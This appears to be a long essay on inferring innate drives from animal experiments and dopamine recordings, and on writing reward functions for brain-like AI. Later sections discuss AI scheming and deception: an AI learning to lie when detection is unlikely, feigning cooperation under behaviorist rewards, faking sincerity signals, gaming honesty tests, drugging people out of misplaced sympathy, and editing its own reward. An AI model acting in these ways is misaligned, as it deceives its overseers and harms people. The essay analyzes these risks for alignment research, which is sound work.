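| Hungry | Rubber stopper | Little change |
| Hungry | Chow | −37% |
| Hungry | Peanut butter | −54% |
| Hungry | Peanut butter in a container the mouse couldn't open | −39% |
| Hungry | Hidden peanut butter that the mouse could only smell | −12%, gone within 8 minutes |
| Well fed | Chow | Little change |
| Well fed | Peanut butter | −24% |

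When Chen and colleagues took the chow away after two minutes, the activity returned, but more than ten times as slowly as it had fallen. They concluded that the cells anticipate how much a meal will reduce the need for food. This anticipation seems partly learned. Mice new to chocolate responded to it the first time, but by the fourth time they responded more than twice as fast.

These results were puzzling, because cells that fall silent before a meal can hardly be what keeps a mouse eating. Zachary Knight, who led the research, suggested that the cells mainly control the search for food. He told UCSF (2015) that a drug acting on them might affect "the decision to go to the grocery store" more than the decision to take another bite.

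His group found a different answer a year later. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) stimulated AgRP neurons in well-fed mice for an hour with no food present, then stopped and offered food. The mice ate almost as much as they did after a night without food, even the first time, so they hadn't needed to learn to do this. Even one minute of stimulation more than doubled what they ate, and waiting half an hour before offering food reduced the effect only modestly. The stimulation also made later food more rewarding. Mice pressed a lever many times for it and came to prefer a flavor they had disliked if they tasted it just after stimulation.

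Betley's group found that mice learn to avoid flavors paired with activity in AgRP neurons, while Knight's group found that they learn to prefer flavors that follow it. Both groups reported that mice will not press a lever to turn the cells off. Mice will press one to turn the cells on, but only if they have done so before with food available.

Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, partly reconciled these results. Stimulating AgRP neurons increased the dopamine response to food and weakened the response to cocaine, but it did not raise average dopamine levels in the nucleus accumbens when no food was around. Briefly silencing dopamine neurons whenever a mouse approached food reduced how much the mouse ate but not how often it approached. Bacharach and colleagues conclude that hunger is unpleasant and also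 makes eating more rewarding.

### Which part of the rule changed

Nobody needed these experiments to know that a hunger drive exists. They changed what we know about its triggers and about how triggers and inner states combine, which are levels 2 and 3 of the six-level scheme. A rough version of the revised rule, which goes beyond what any of these researchers have proposed, would be:

```
hunger = energy shortage × (1 − promise of food)
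appetite = average hunger over roughly the past half hour
reward = food quality × appetite − hunger
```

A mouse that has gone without food for hours might have hunger and appetite levels of 10 each. When it sees chow with a promise of 0.9, its hunger falls to 1 but its appetite hardly changes. If the chow has a quality of 1, the first bite gives a reward of about 10 − 1 = 9. If the reward depended on current hunger instead of appetite, it would be 1 − 1 = 0, and the mouse would have no reason to eat the chow.

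The rule also fits both flavor experiments. Suppose stimulation holds hunger and appetite at 10, and a gel without calories has a quality of 0.5. Eating the gel during stimulation gives 0.5 × 10 − 10 = −5, so the mouse should learn to avoid that flavor. Eating it just after stimulation gives slightly less than 0.5 × 10 − 0 = 5, so the mouse should learn to like it. Nobody has shown that quality and appetite multiply, and other rules would fit as well.

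Behavior alone could have revealed part of this. People say that hunger is unpleasant, and psychologists already knew that hunger makes food more rewarding. But in an ordinary animal, the need for food, the unpleasant signal and the appetite rise together, and an experimenter can't remove the signal just before a meal while leaving the appetite. The drop in the signal at the sight of food would also have been easy to miss. If a hungry mouse came to like a place where it could see food, an observer would naturally explain this by the learned value of food, not by relief at seeing it.

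The difference between hunger and thirst would have been even harder to find from behavior alone, because hungry and thirsty animals both search and work for what they need, then consume it. When Chen and colleagues stimulated thirst neurons for an hour before offering water, mice drank no more than usual, but they drank intensely when the stimulation continued while water was available. *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* concludes that animals drink to end an unpleasant signal. Drive reduction may therefore be roughly right for thirst but an incomplete account of hunger.

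The researchers still learned what the signals meant from behavior, by measuring what mice avoided, ate and worked for. Controlling the cells let them create situations that no ordinary experiment could, such as a mouse with a full stomach and an active hunger signal. In terms of inverse reinforcement learning, this gave them new environments in which to observe the animal's choices.

Identifying a drive with the cells that seem to produce it is also risky. The review *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* reports that destroying AgRP neurons in adult mice can make them starve, but destroying them in newborns has little effect on feeding. A young brain can apparently develop another way to make a mouse eat. *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* notes that even the result in adults is inconsistent. *AgRP neurons trigger long-term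 potentiation and facilitate food seeking* reports that mice that lost most of these cells as newborns have some trouble learning where food is, though they perform normally in a water maze that doesn't involve food.

A cell that makes an animal eat does not necessarily make it hungry. In *Hypothalamic control of interoceptive hunger*, Siemian, Arenivar and colleagues (2021) trained mice to give one response when they had fasted and another when they were full. Stimulating AgRP neurons in full mice made them respond as if they had fasted. Stimulating a second group of cells, which also causes eating, did not. The researchers needed this carefully designed behavioral test to tell the two groups of cells apart.

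### Parental care in mice

Virgin male mice usually attack pups, but fathers look after them. In 2014 Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues traced parental care to cells in the medial preoptic area, part of the hypothalamus, that contain a small signaling molecule called galanin. Destroying many of these cells impaired care in both sexes. Stimulating the cells in virgin males stopped the attacks and made the mice groom the pups.

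Much of this was already clear from behavior. Males change from attacking pups to caring for them after they mate, so they must already have had the capacity for care. Rats that pressed a bar for more pups had shown that pups can be rewarding. Wu and colleagues located the switch at level 6 but didn't change the description of what triggers it.

In 2018, Johannes Kohl, Dulac and colleagues showed that the galanin cells consist of groups that send signals to different places. Stimulating the connection to one midbrain area made mice groom pups more. Stimulating the connection to an area with many dopamine neurons made them climb a barrier more often to reach pups, but didn't increase grooming. Stimulating a third connection, to the amygdala, reduced their interest in other adults.

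So wanting to reach a pup, caring for it and ignoring other company are partly separate. An observer could have suspected this from mice that were good at one and bad at another, but such differences have many possible causes, as the psychiatric conditions showed. A designer who wants to reproduce only the motive now has some reason to think it can exist without the movements. The experiments don't show how rewarding a pup is, or which of its sights, sounds and smells matter most.

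### Bonding without the oxytocin receptor

Prairie voles, small North American rodents, form lasting pairs. In the standard test, a vole spends three hours in a chamber with its partner tethered at one end and a stranger at the other. Bonded voles spend most of that time huddled with their partner. From the 1990s on, researchers found that infusing the hormone oxytocin into the brain encouraged bonding and that blocking its receptor with drugs prevented bonding. The oxytocin receptor became part of the textbook explanation of attachment.

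In 2023 Kristen Berendzen, Devanand Manoli and colleagues used gene editing to breed voles with no working oxytocin receptor. The voles still preferred their partners and rejected strangers. Females gave birth and produced milk, although fewer of their pups survived to weaning.

The conflict with the earlier results has two main possible explanations. The drugs may also have acted on other receptors, or voles that lack the receptor from conception may develop another route to bonding, much as newborn mice seem to manage without AgRP neurons. In either case, "stay close to the individual you have mated and lived with, and drive others away" still describes prairie voles as well as it did before researchers found the receptor's role, even though that role now looks smaller.

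The oxytocin receptor seems to affect how quickly bonds form. Annaliese Beery's group reported in 2025 that voles without it took up to a week to form a preference for a familiar companion of the same sex, compared with about a day for ordinary voles. If bonds between mates are also slower to form without the receptor, oxytocin matters more to how the drive trains the learner (level 5) than to what the drive rewards. Researchers could have detected the slower bonding by watching voles more often, but they would not have known that the missing receptor caused it.

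### A bird that scores its own song

A young zebra finch memorizes an adult's song and then practices for weeks until its own song matches. In 1965 Masakazu Konishi deafened white-crowned sparrows that had heard their species' song but not yet practiced it, and they never learned to sing it properly. Konishi concluded that a bird compares its own song with a memory. That conclusion already provides most of a functional specification, in which the trigger is the bird's own song and the reward depends on how well it matches the memory.

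Later experiments supported the reward part without recording from any cells. In 2007 Evren Tumer and Michael Brainard played a burst of noise whenever a finch sang a certain syllable below a chosen pitch. The bird soon raised the pitch enough to avoid most of the noise, so hearing its song spoiled acted as a punishment.

Vikram Gadagkar, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues (2016) then recorded dopamine neurons in singing finches while distorting one syllable with noise about half the time. The neurons fired less after a distorted syllable and more after an undistorted one. So the signal depended on how each performance differed from what the bird had come to expect, like the prediction error δ. Noise is not a natural singing mistake, but in 2025 Gadagkar's group reported that dopamine in young finches also rose after versions of a syllable that were closer to how they would sing it as adults.

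These recordings mostly confirmed a rule that researchers had inferred from behavior, and added details about timing and training. A less expected result came from Andrea Roeser, Goldberg and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that when a male sang to a female, his dopamine neurons mostly stopped responding to errors in the song and responded to her calls instead. Males sing nearly the same song when practicing alone and when courting, so an observer would not easily discover that the reward signal depends on something different in each case. The response to her calls looks a little like a reward for approval, but the recordings can't show whether a female's call is innately rewarding or whether males have learned what it leads to.

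### What complete recordings can miss

These experiments worked because researchers already had a good idea of what the animal was doing. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) showed what can happen without such an idea by applying standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 1970s microprocessor. They had a complete wiring map, could record every transistor and could repeat any experiment exactly. The processor's "behaviors" were three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders.

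"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied neuroscience methods to a simulated processor running video games. Disabling one transistor at a time revealed some that only one game needed in order to start. Each of these transistors does a small, general job that one game happens to require, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a Donkey Kong transistor. Other methods found transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the screen, and rhythms that resembled brain waves. None of these findings came close to an engineer's explanation of the processor in terms of registers, arithmetic and instructions.

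The comparison with a microprocessor is somewhat unfair to research on innate drives. A microprocessor is built to run any program, whereas recent cell atlases suggest that the hypothalamus contains many types of cell with specialized jobs. Stimulating AgRP neurons also reliably makes mice eat, while no single transistor reliably makes the chip run Donkey Kong. But the names "hunger neuron" and "parenting neuron" rest on the same kind of evidence that would have led researchers to label a "Donkey Kong transistor", so it is worth asking what else these cells do.

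John Krakauer and colleagues (2017) argue that researchers should break a behavior into its parts and work out what problem it solves before they study the brain, because otherwise they won't know what to look for there. One of their examples is the slowness of people with Parkinson's disease. Behavioral tests showed that patients could move as fast and as accurately as other people but were reluctant to do so, which points to a problem with motivation. A researcher who took the slowness for an inability to move quickly would instead search for a fault in the control of movement.

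Hunger is a good example of why circuits matter. Good behavioral tests existed for decades without revealing that the hunger signal drops before a meal. But there is also a strong case for studying behavior first, which Krakauer and colleagues make without claiming that circuits are unimportant. Reconciling the results on AgRP neurons took a decade of experiments, and each advance depended on a better test of what mice liked or wanted.

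### Comparing brains with trained networks

Another way to use recordings is to guess a brain area's objective, train an artificial network on that objective, and see whether the network comes to resemble the brain area. For example, researchers show the same pictures to both and use the network's activity to predict the responses of recorded neurons. The accuracy of these predictions is the network's brain-similarity score. In principle, the objective that produces the highest score is the best candidate for the brain area's own.

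The scores are poor evidence for the objective, since Mineault and colleagues found that they barely differ between the candidates. In the same year, Colin Conwell and colleagues compared more than 200 networks with human visual cortex. Networks with different designs and training objectives predicted brain activity about equally well, while the choice of training images mattered more. One reason is that the method fits new weights between the network and the neurons, and this flexibility can hide real differences between networks.

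Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf trained more than 600 vision models and found that as models grow, their similarity to the brain levels off, while their similarity to human behavior in recognizing objects keeps increasing. For now, behavior may be more useful than neural recordings for distinguishing between good models.

These studies also examine how the visual cortex learns to see, not innate rewards. A network could match the visual cortex closely without helping to explain why people care what others think of them. An equivalent test for social drives would need recordings from the hypothalamus during social encounters and networks trained with different social rewards.

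### Reading rewards from dopamine

If dopamine carries the prediction error δ, researchers could work backward from it to the reward. Rearranging the definition of δ gives:

r = δ + V(current state) − γV(next state)

They could estimate the values V from the animal's choices and measure δ directly. To see how this would help, consider again the baby whose coo brings a smile with probability 0.8, with milk following half of the smiles. Behavior could not show whether smiles were innately worth 1 or milk was innately worth 2. Once the baby has learned what to expect, however, the errors differ:

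| Innate rule | Error at a smile | Error if milk follows | Error if no milk follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile worth 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Milk worth 2 | 0.2 | +1 | −1 |
| Milk worth 2, plus a smile bonus of 1 that the baby pays back | 0.2 | +1 | −1 |

Two babies may coo equally often, but one that wants milk is pleasantly surprised when it comes and disappointed when it doesn't, while one that likes smiles for their own sake is indifferent to the milk. Recording the prediction error, δ, would therefore distinguish the first two rules without any change in the mother's behavior. It would not distinguish the last two, because a shaping bonus changes the reward and the learned values by amounts that cancel in δ.

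Recording dopamine at the first encounter with a smile, before any learning, could help distinguish an innate reward for smiles from a reward for milk alone. An innate reward for smiles would produce a prediction error of 1, and a reward for milk alone would produce none. But an innate expectation that smiles lead to something good would also produce an error of 1, so dopamine recordings leave some of the same ambiguities as behavior.

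Measuring an animal's first encounter with a food can also show how much of its response is learned. When Bacharach and colleagues stimulated AgRP neurons in mice and gave them chocolate-flavored pellets for the first time, the dopamine response was modest, but it grew substantially once the mice had experience with the pellets. A researcher who recorded only experienced mice would have overestimated how innately rewarding the food was.

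Brain-informed inverse reinforcement learning would look for the reward function that best predicts an animal's choices and dopamine signals together, rather than its choices alone. Suppose two reward functions give the observed choices the same probability, but the first gives the observed dopamine signal three times the probability that the second does. The choices alone can't distinguish between them, but the combined evidence favors the first by three to one. Mineault and colleagues support combining evidence in this way because they think no single one of Marr's levels is likely to be enough for AI safety.

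The experiment with salt-deprived rats did not show whether the reward for salt rises steadily with need or changes abruptly at some level of need. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies Keramati and Gutkin's formula to the dopamine that rats release when they taste salt. Under the formula, salt is rewarding below the set point and punishing at it. If D is again the square of the distance from the set point, 10 units of salt have a reward value of 100 for a rat that is 10 units short, 0 for a rat that is 5 units short, and −100 for a rat that needs none. Recording dopamine at several levels of need would test whether the reward follows this formula or changes abruptly.

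Inferring innate drives from dopamine recordings is difficult in practice. The recordings measure fluorescence or electric current, so researchers also have to estimate how much reward one unit represents. Reward prediction error doesn't explain everything dopamine does, and different dopamine neurons may carry different signals. In people, researchers have measured dopamine from moment to moment only in patients having brain electrodes implanted for medical reasons. Evidence about pride or compassion would therefore have to come from animals, which may not feel either, or from patients playing simple games during surgery.

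### Wiring maps

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes writes that his "armchair hypothesizing" about social drives needs grounding in wiring maps and other experimental data. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes how a map could help find the signal he calls "thinking of a conspecific". Researchers would first locate an innate detector, such as the one for faces, then list the cells it sends signals to and study each in turn. A map would also constrain the theory. If it showed no path from the face detector to any part of the hypothalamus involved in social behavior, that would cast serious doubt on Byrnes's proposed circuit.

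A map of connections doesn't show what the connections do. Biologists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, and they still can't use it to predict most of the worm's behavior. In 2024 researchers published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with roughly 70 million in a mouse's.

AgRP neurons, which are involved in hunger, influence dopamine neurons without connecting to them directly. To find the indirect route, Bacharach and colleagues stimulated six of the AgRP neurons' connections separately and measured the dopamine response to food. The connection to the paraventricular hypothalamus had the strongest effect. The connection to the neighboring lateral hypothalamus had little effect, although anyone guessing from a map of the connections would probably have chosen it, because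 that region has a large and well-studied connection to dopamine neurons.

The appetite that persists after AgRP neurons stop firing seems to depend on neuropeptide Y, a signaling molecule the neurons release, according to *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*. A circuit map might show which cells release the molecule and which have receptors for it, but researchers had to stimulate the neurons to learn that the effect lasts for tens of minutes.

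The same piece of pseudocode can also correspond to several different circuits. For example, Byrnes lists three ways the brain could stop training its spider predictor when attention is elsewhere. It could set the error signal to zero, turn off a separate signal that controls the rate of learning, or let learning slow down because the cortex responds less strongly to things it isn't attending to. A wiring map might help tell these apart. The first two would be the same line of pseudocode, but the third could behave differently, because a weak response in the cortex might still allow a little learning. If so, people who often daydreamed about the same thing while spiders were around would gradually become uneasy about it, and a long experiment could test for that without a map.

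## How exact a specification must be to be useful in an AI system

A programmer who wants to give an AI system something like human compassion has to write down what triggers the reward and how the triggers combine, which are levels 2 and 3 of the six-level scheme. A level 1 statement, such as "people have a drive for approval", doesn't give enough detail to program. Level 6, which cells produce the drive, is unnecessary because the AI will have no hypothalamus. The program must also detect the triggers and train the learner (levels 4 and 5), but it may not have to do either the way a brain does. How closely it has to match the brain depends on how much small differences in a reward function change the goals the AI ends up with.

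### Why a rough account might be enough

Even Byrnes wouldn't copy human social drives exactly. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), he imagines that someone has worked out how the cortex learns and asks him what reward function to give a brain-like AI. He would start from Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, but leave out Schadenfreude Reward, which makes people enjoy an enemy's suffering, and Provocation Reward, which makes them pick fights. He also sees no use for the drives behind play, loneliness, lust or the wish to be feared.

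In his simplified rule, reward is the product of arousal, a friend-or-enemy number and the other person's pleasure. A programmer could remove both unwanted rewards by keeping the friend-or-enemy number at zero or above. Such an AI could still stand up to bullies. Suppose it sees a bully tormenting a child, with an arousal of 2 and a friend-or-enemy number of 0.5 for each of them. These multiply to 1, so its reward is the sum of the two people's pleasure. If the bully's pleasure is 0.2 and the child's is −0.6, the reward is −0.4. If the AI steps in, the child's pleasure rises to 0 and the bully's falls to −0.2 out of annoyance, so the reward rises to −0.2. The AI therefore prefers to step in, even though it has no ill will toward the bully.

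A few circuits may also explain most of what matters. Byrnes imagines listing every innate reaction behind human social emotions in order of importance. He is open to the possibility that the top one, two or three would reproduce the main phenomena and some 500 others would add only subtle details. In *Two paths forward*, a chapter of his series on brain-like AI, he suggests hoping to understand the 20 percent of the circuitry that accounts for 80 percent of human social behavior. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has made the list. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he says he wants to show what kinds of algorithm to look for, not to describe any of them completely.

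The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, gives a more general reason to tolerate errors. He thinks designers should aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. Its motives can be quite strange, as long as they lead it to refuse whenever it actually has the chance. Similarly, an image classifier can make mistakes no human would make and still be reliable enough to use. He accepts that motives may have to be exactly right in an AI that pursues long-term goals with enormous power, because extreme optimization magnifies small flaws.

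Carlsmith bases some of his optimism on current AI models, which learn concepts such as honesty from human writing early in their training. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to be much harder to align than these models, so this evidence may not apply to it. Carlsmith also thinks relying on alien motives in AIs smarter than people would be extremely dangerous, and he notes that people would find it harder to predict how such motives apply to new cases.

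### Lying and getting caught

The best argument for precision is that two similar-looking reward functions can produce very different agents. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of a penalty for lying that actually penalizes getting caught.

Suppose an AI gets a reward of 1 for each lie and a penalty of 10 if someone detects it. When people detect 20 percent of its lies, the average reward for lying is 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1, so the AI learns to tell the truth. If it later becomes skilled enough that people detect only 5 percent, the average rises to 1 − 0.05 × 10 = +0.5. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers the break-even detection rate from 10 percent to 1 percent, but a capable enough AI could get below that too.

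In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes extends this argument to nearly all the reward functions AI researchers now use. He calls a reward function behaviorist if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. He expects such rewards to produce an AI that pretends to cooperate while it looks for chances to do harm.

Byrnes thinks human social rewards are different because they respond to thoughts. For example, a person can feel ashamed of a lie that nobody will ever discover. *Reward Function Design*, his introduction to the subject, compares these rewards to interpretability, which means working out what a neural network represents from its internal activity. One reader objected that an AI might learn to cheat internally too, by faking whatever inner signal the reward function uses to detect sincerity. Byrnes partly agreed, and noted that a reward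 for curiosity also depends on the AI's inner state and is no safer.

Human honesty may depend on the risk of exposure. When Byrnes feels tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. If honesty needs at least a slight chance of detection, an AI far more capable than the people around it would stop being honest. On reflection, he thinks pride matters more. He worries about getting caught even in lies that the other person wouldn't mind, but he is hardly bothered when he annoys people by disagreeing with them, as long as he is sure he's right. He concludes that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the designer sets things up correctly.

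This is a serious problem for anyone who infers drives from behavior. Most people live among others who might catch them lying, so "lying feels bad" and "risking exposure feels bad" predict almost the same conduct. As with smiles and milk, the two rules predict clearly different conduct only when the environment changes, and a powerful AI's own power would change its environment.

### How strong Sympathy Reward should be

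A designer who had the right rule could still get its strength wrong. Sympathy Reward alone would make an AI want people to feel as much pleasure as possible. Byrnes imagines such an AI strapping everyone to tables and attaching them to heroin drips. People feel a weaker version of this motivation. According to *Social drives 1*, sympathy gives us some motivation to slip antidepressants into unhappy people's drinks against their wishes. Approval Reward usually prevents this by making people take pride in following norms and respecting what others want.

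In a dialogue with himself, Byrnes argues that at some intermediate strength, Sympathy Reward should matter without taking over, since it would override every other motive if it were extremely strong and do nothing if it were extremely weak. His pessimistic side replies that the argument isn't conclusive and doesn't show what the right strength is.

An example with invented numbers shows a further difficulty. Let w be the strength of Sympathy Reward. Helping someone with a chore takes the AI 1 unit of effort and gives the person 4 units of pleasure, so the AI helps only if 4w is more than 1, or w is above 0.25. Drugging someone against their will gives them 10 units of pleasure but lowers the AI's pride by 5, so the AI refuses only if 10w is less than 5, or w is below 0.5. Any setting between 0.25 and 0.5 gives a helpful AI that doesn't drug people.

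Suppose somebody invents a drug that gives 100 units of pleasure. The AI will refuse to use it only if w is below 0.05, and at that setting it won't help with chores either. No value of w works unless the AI's objection to drugging people grows along with the pleasure. So a designer who had measured the human balance perfectly might still choose the wrong balance for a world with new technology. A measurement based on behavior would also be only as accurate as its model of human error.

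### The same drives in a different life

Byrnes is sure that a brain-like AI will fall outside the human range in some respects. It is unlikely to have a human body or grow up in a human community, and its drives will probably be an incomplete copy of human ones. Designers therefore couldn't predict its behavior just by looking at people. They would have to understand how innate drives combine with experience to form moral intuitions, and Byrnes says nobody has written that textbook yet.

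Even leaving out spite could have side effects. In Byrnes's theory, the brain recognizes other people's feelings partly by briefly simulating them with its own emotions, so an AI that lacked a major human emotion might misread people who have it. He suggests that designers may have to include spite at a very low level, perhaps only during training. One reader suspects that the responses to friends and enemies develop from the same processes, so the more capable a system became, the more it would resist attempts to separate them.

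An AI's power could also weaken its Approval Reward. If approval matters more when the stakes feel high, as Byrnes now thinks, an AI with little to fear from people might care little about their opinion. A reader similarly noted that people don't seek the approval of birds. A programmer could fix this by setting the AI's arousal directly instead of letting it track the stakes, but only if they knew that the human rule worked this way.

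Upbringing can't replace the innate drives. Some people have raised wolves or chimpanzees as members of the family and been badly injured by them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher whom Byrnes quotes, argues that a child's kindness in response to loving parents depends on machinery that evolution built. He thinks it would be easier to program an AI to be nice unconditionally than to program it to become nice if its parents are kind.

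Drives without a suitable upbringing may not be enough either, since severe neglect harms children and people from different cultures have different moral ideas. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI might run a thousand times faster than a person and so gain 20 years of experience in about a week. Thousands of hours of live conversation would then take up most of its training time, so he would like it to learn mainly by watching videos. Nobody knows whether human drives would produce humanlike values after such an upbringing. The AI would also keep learning after it left the lab, and might drop its early habits as grown children do.

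### What an implementation would need

In his July 2026 post, Byrnes lists three ingredients for putting social drives into an AI. For the first, he compares copying the brain with using interpretability and with writing the concepts by hand. For the other two, the only plausible plan he can think of is copying the brain, so the remaining entries in those rows extend his comparison.

| What the AI needs | Copying the brain | Interpretability | Hand-coding |
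|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts of human emotions that the reward code can read | Give the AI similar emotions and train predictors on them | Let it learn from videos, then find and label its concepts | Write the concepts into the AI's model of the world |
| Attention to people and their feelings | Build in detectors for people and a reward for attending to them | Check whether the AI is thinking about a person | Choose the detectors and set their thresholds |
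| Thoughts about people that trigger reward | Use a circuit like the one for compassion | Give reward when labeled concepts become active | Write the reward rule and choose whose approval counts |

The first ingredient raises the symbol grounding problem again. Byrnes suspects that writing the concepts by hand doesn't make sense, because listing emotions is easy but the AI still has to learn how each one relates to faces, voices and situations, which is the hard part. He leans toward interpretability, which has an advantage over evolution because programmers can inspect a trained network and label what they find, which the genome can't do with a brain.

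But programmers who label a concept must decide whether to keep updating the label. Suppose they label a concept "this person is pleased" and keep correcting it with new examples. The AI will eventually find situations, perhaps involving new technology, that the labeling process gets wrong, and it will learn to value them. If the programmers stop correcting the label, the AI's understanding will keep changing until the label no longer means what it did. The imprinted gosling's fixed predictor has this second problem. Byrnes has no clean solution, though he leans toward continued updating because people already face the problem it creates. The choice concerns level 5, how signals train the learner, which is especially hard to infer from behavior.

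Byrnes also thinks that all three approaches to the first ingredient would benefit from a complete working model of human emotions and moods. He says that no such model exists, that he doesn't know how to get one soon, and that it isn't clear whether the pieces we have are enough. A full wiring map of a human brain, with a great deal of interpretation, might provide one. Because he can't yet get that map, he plans to infer the drives from outside by studying research on personality, in the hope of working out how innate drives of different strengths lead to different adult characters.

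A behavioral specification would be most useful for the second ingredient. Experiments with newborns and chicks have already identified rough triggers, such as the arrangement of a face, direct gaze and the way living things move. Engineers can build better detectors for faces and speech than the brainstem has, so they don't need to know how the brainstem's detectors work. They may not want the same triggers either. Human detectors also seem to respond to appealing animals, but Byrnes would tune an AI's detectors to people and let it treat animals well because people want it to. He would still copy the brain's general method of making sure that the AI is attending to a person and thinking about that person's feelings.

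For the third ingredient, behavioral evidence can supply part of the rule, such as whether approval matters more when the stakes are high. Byrnes thinks an AI could develop Sympathy Reward by watching videos, but Approval Reward would require live people who judge it. For example, someone might give it a problem and say "great!" when it finds the answer. Programmers could use video classifiers to choose whose approval rewards the AI.

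### A goal in words and a reward in code

"The AI should want people to be happy" is a goal in words. Byrnes distinguishes between describing the motives an AI should have, which people usually do in ordinary language, and designing a reward function, which has to be code that runs. The description can ignore the question of which learned patterns in the AI stand for a person or for that person's wishes. The code can't. A first attempt at Sympathy Reward might be:

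```
if thinking_of_person:
    reward = reward + w × arousal × their_pleasure
```

The second line is easy to write, but `their_pleasure` needs a source for its value. If the source is a smile detector, the AI will learn to want smiles, including forced ones. If it is the AI's own beliefs, the AI can gain reward by convincing itself that people are fine. Most findings in psychology are closer to the goal as stated in words. A programmer can't tell from "people want approval" what to connect to either variable.

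An AI can also end up with the wrong goals when its code does exactly what the programmer intended. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The brain's reward function would rate the drug as good, but they act on their learned values, which rate it as bad. Some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids, so in a sense they edit their own reward function. We approve of this in people, but a programmer would have good reason to worry about an AI that did the same.

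The same reward can also lead to different motives. An AI that gets reward when a particular person approves of it could learn to be honest or to seem honest. Byrnes expects it to learn to seem honest first, because the person reacts to how honest the AI seems. He prefers a less direct route, in which the AI dislikes confusion, comes to admire people who explain things clearly, and then takes pride in being like them. He thinks this is how he became so concerned with honesty, though he is unsure of the mechanism. A designer who knew only that honest people take pride in honesty would not know which reward to write.

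Byrnes asks why anyone who could express the desired goal perfectly in code would use reward at all. They could delete the reinforcement learning and give the goal directly to the part of the AI that makes plans. Reward functions are useful because nobody can express the goal perfectly, which is also why a designer has to predict what an AI will learn from them.

### Testing rewards in artificial agents

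Designers could try to avoid the neuroscience by giving many candidate rewards to artificial agents and keeping whichever works best. Singh and colleagues used this approach to find rewards that helped simulated animals eat. A reader of Byrnes's series similarly proposed varying the strengths of social drives in simulated agents to see which settings keep behavior within acceptable limits.

Such experiments could answer some questions that observing people can't. Researchers could remove spite from an agent and test whether it still recognizes spite in others. They could look for a workable range of Sympathy Reward and check whether that range still works after the invention of a stronger drug. They could test theories about people, for example by lowering arousal in an agent with Byrnes's circuit. If two rules produced the same behavior in every test, a designer might not need to know which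 one people have, at least while the AI stayed in situations like those tested.

But tests of honesty, like the penalty for lying, count only the lies that researchers notice. An agent whose lies they miss will get full marks, so choosing the agent with the best score may select for skillful deception. Testing a small agent in a simulation also can't show what it would do if it could overpower everyone. Researchers can't safely give it that power, and an agent that realizes the power is fake may behave differently.

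To learn to care about human feelings, an agent also needs something in its environment that reacts as people do. Programmers who could simulate those reactions accurately would already have solved much of the problem. If a simulated person approves of every cheerful answer, the agent will learn to give cheerful answers. Real people would be better, but training with them is slow, and researchers may need to train many versions of the agent.

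Byrnes doubts that sandbox tests and interpretability would be enough without a theory of how drives and experience produce motives. Tests could replace a lot of knowledge about brain circuits, particularly at levels 4 and 6. But tests alone can't show that an agent kind in the lab will stay kind elsewhere.

### Doubts about copying drives at all

Some critics think a specification of human drives would be unnecessary, and others think it would not be enough. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* proposes that people constantly simulate one another to get along, and that doing what we expect others to want often feels good in itself, even with strangers. If so, an AI that became good at simulating people might already have much of the motive to help them. But the boys with psychopathic tendencies understood other people's thoughts and still cared less about victims, which is evidence against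 relying on this.

*Alignment is social* criticizes current alignment approaches for focusing on individual preferences without a sound theory of how societies work. It says the basic alignment problem of every human society is getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others. If people behave well partly because of neighbors, courts and reputations, an AI with the same drives but without those constraints could behave much worse. One of Byrnes's main concerns about his own approach is that human social instincts may have good effects only in someone who lives at human speed, in a human society, among people of comparable power.

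Other readers think he gives the reward function too much credit. He contrasts a person, who can learn to drive in about a week, with the years of expert work behind self-driving cars. One reader replied that learner drivers already have years of everyday experience and a visual system shaped by evolution, and that engineers have spent a century adapting roads to human abilities. That explains well how people learn so quickly, but it explains less about what they want. AlphaZero, for example, learns equally well whether it is rewarded for winning or losing.

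Marblestone, in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, agrees with Byrnes that some of the most relevant ideas for alignment will come from studying how the brain's steering system trains its learning system. Byrnes's current plan is to build a truth-seeking AI that advises people on the dangers of more powerful AI. He expects it to fail but likes the alternatives even less. He admits that the route from a dislike of confusion to pride in honesty looks absurdly convoluted, and that nobody would have invented it without the human example. He hopes the route is a special case of some simpler principle. Researchers who found that principle could use it to design rewards that no animal has.
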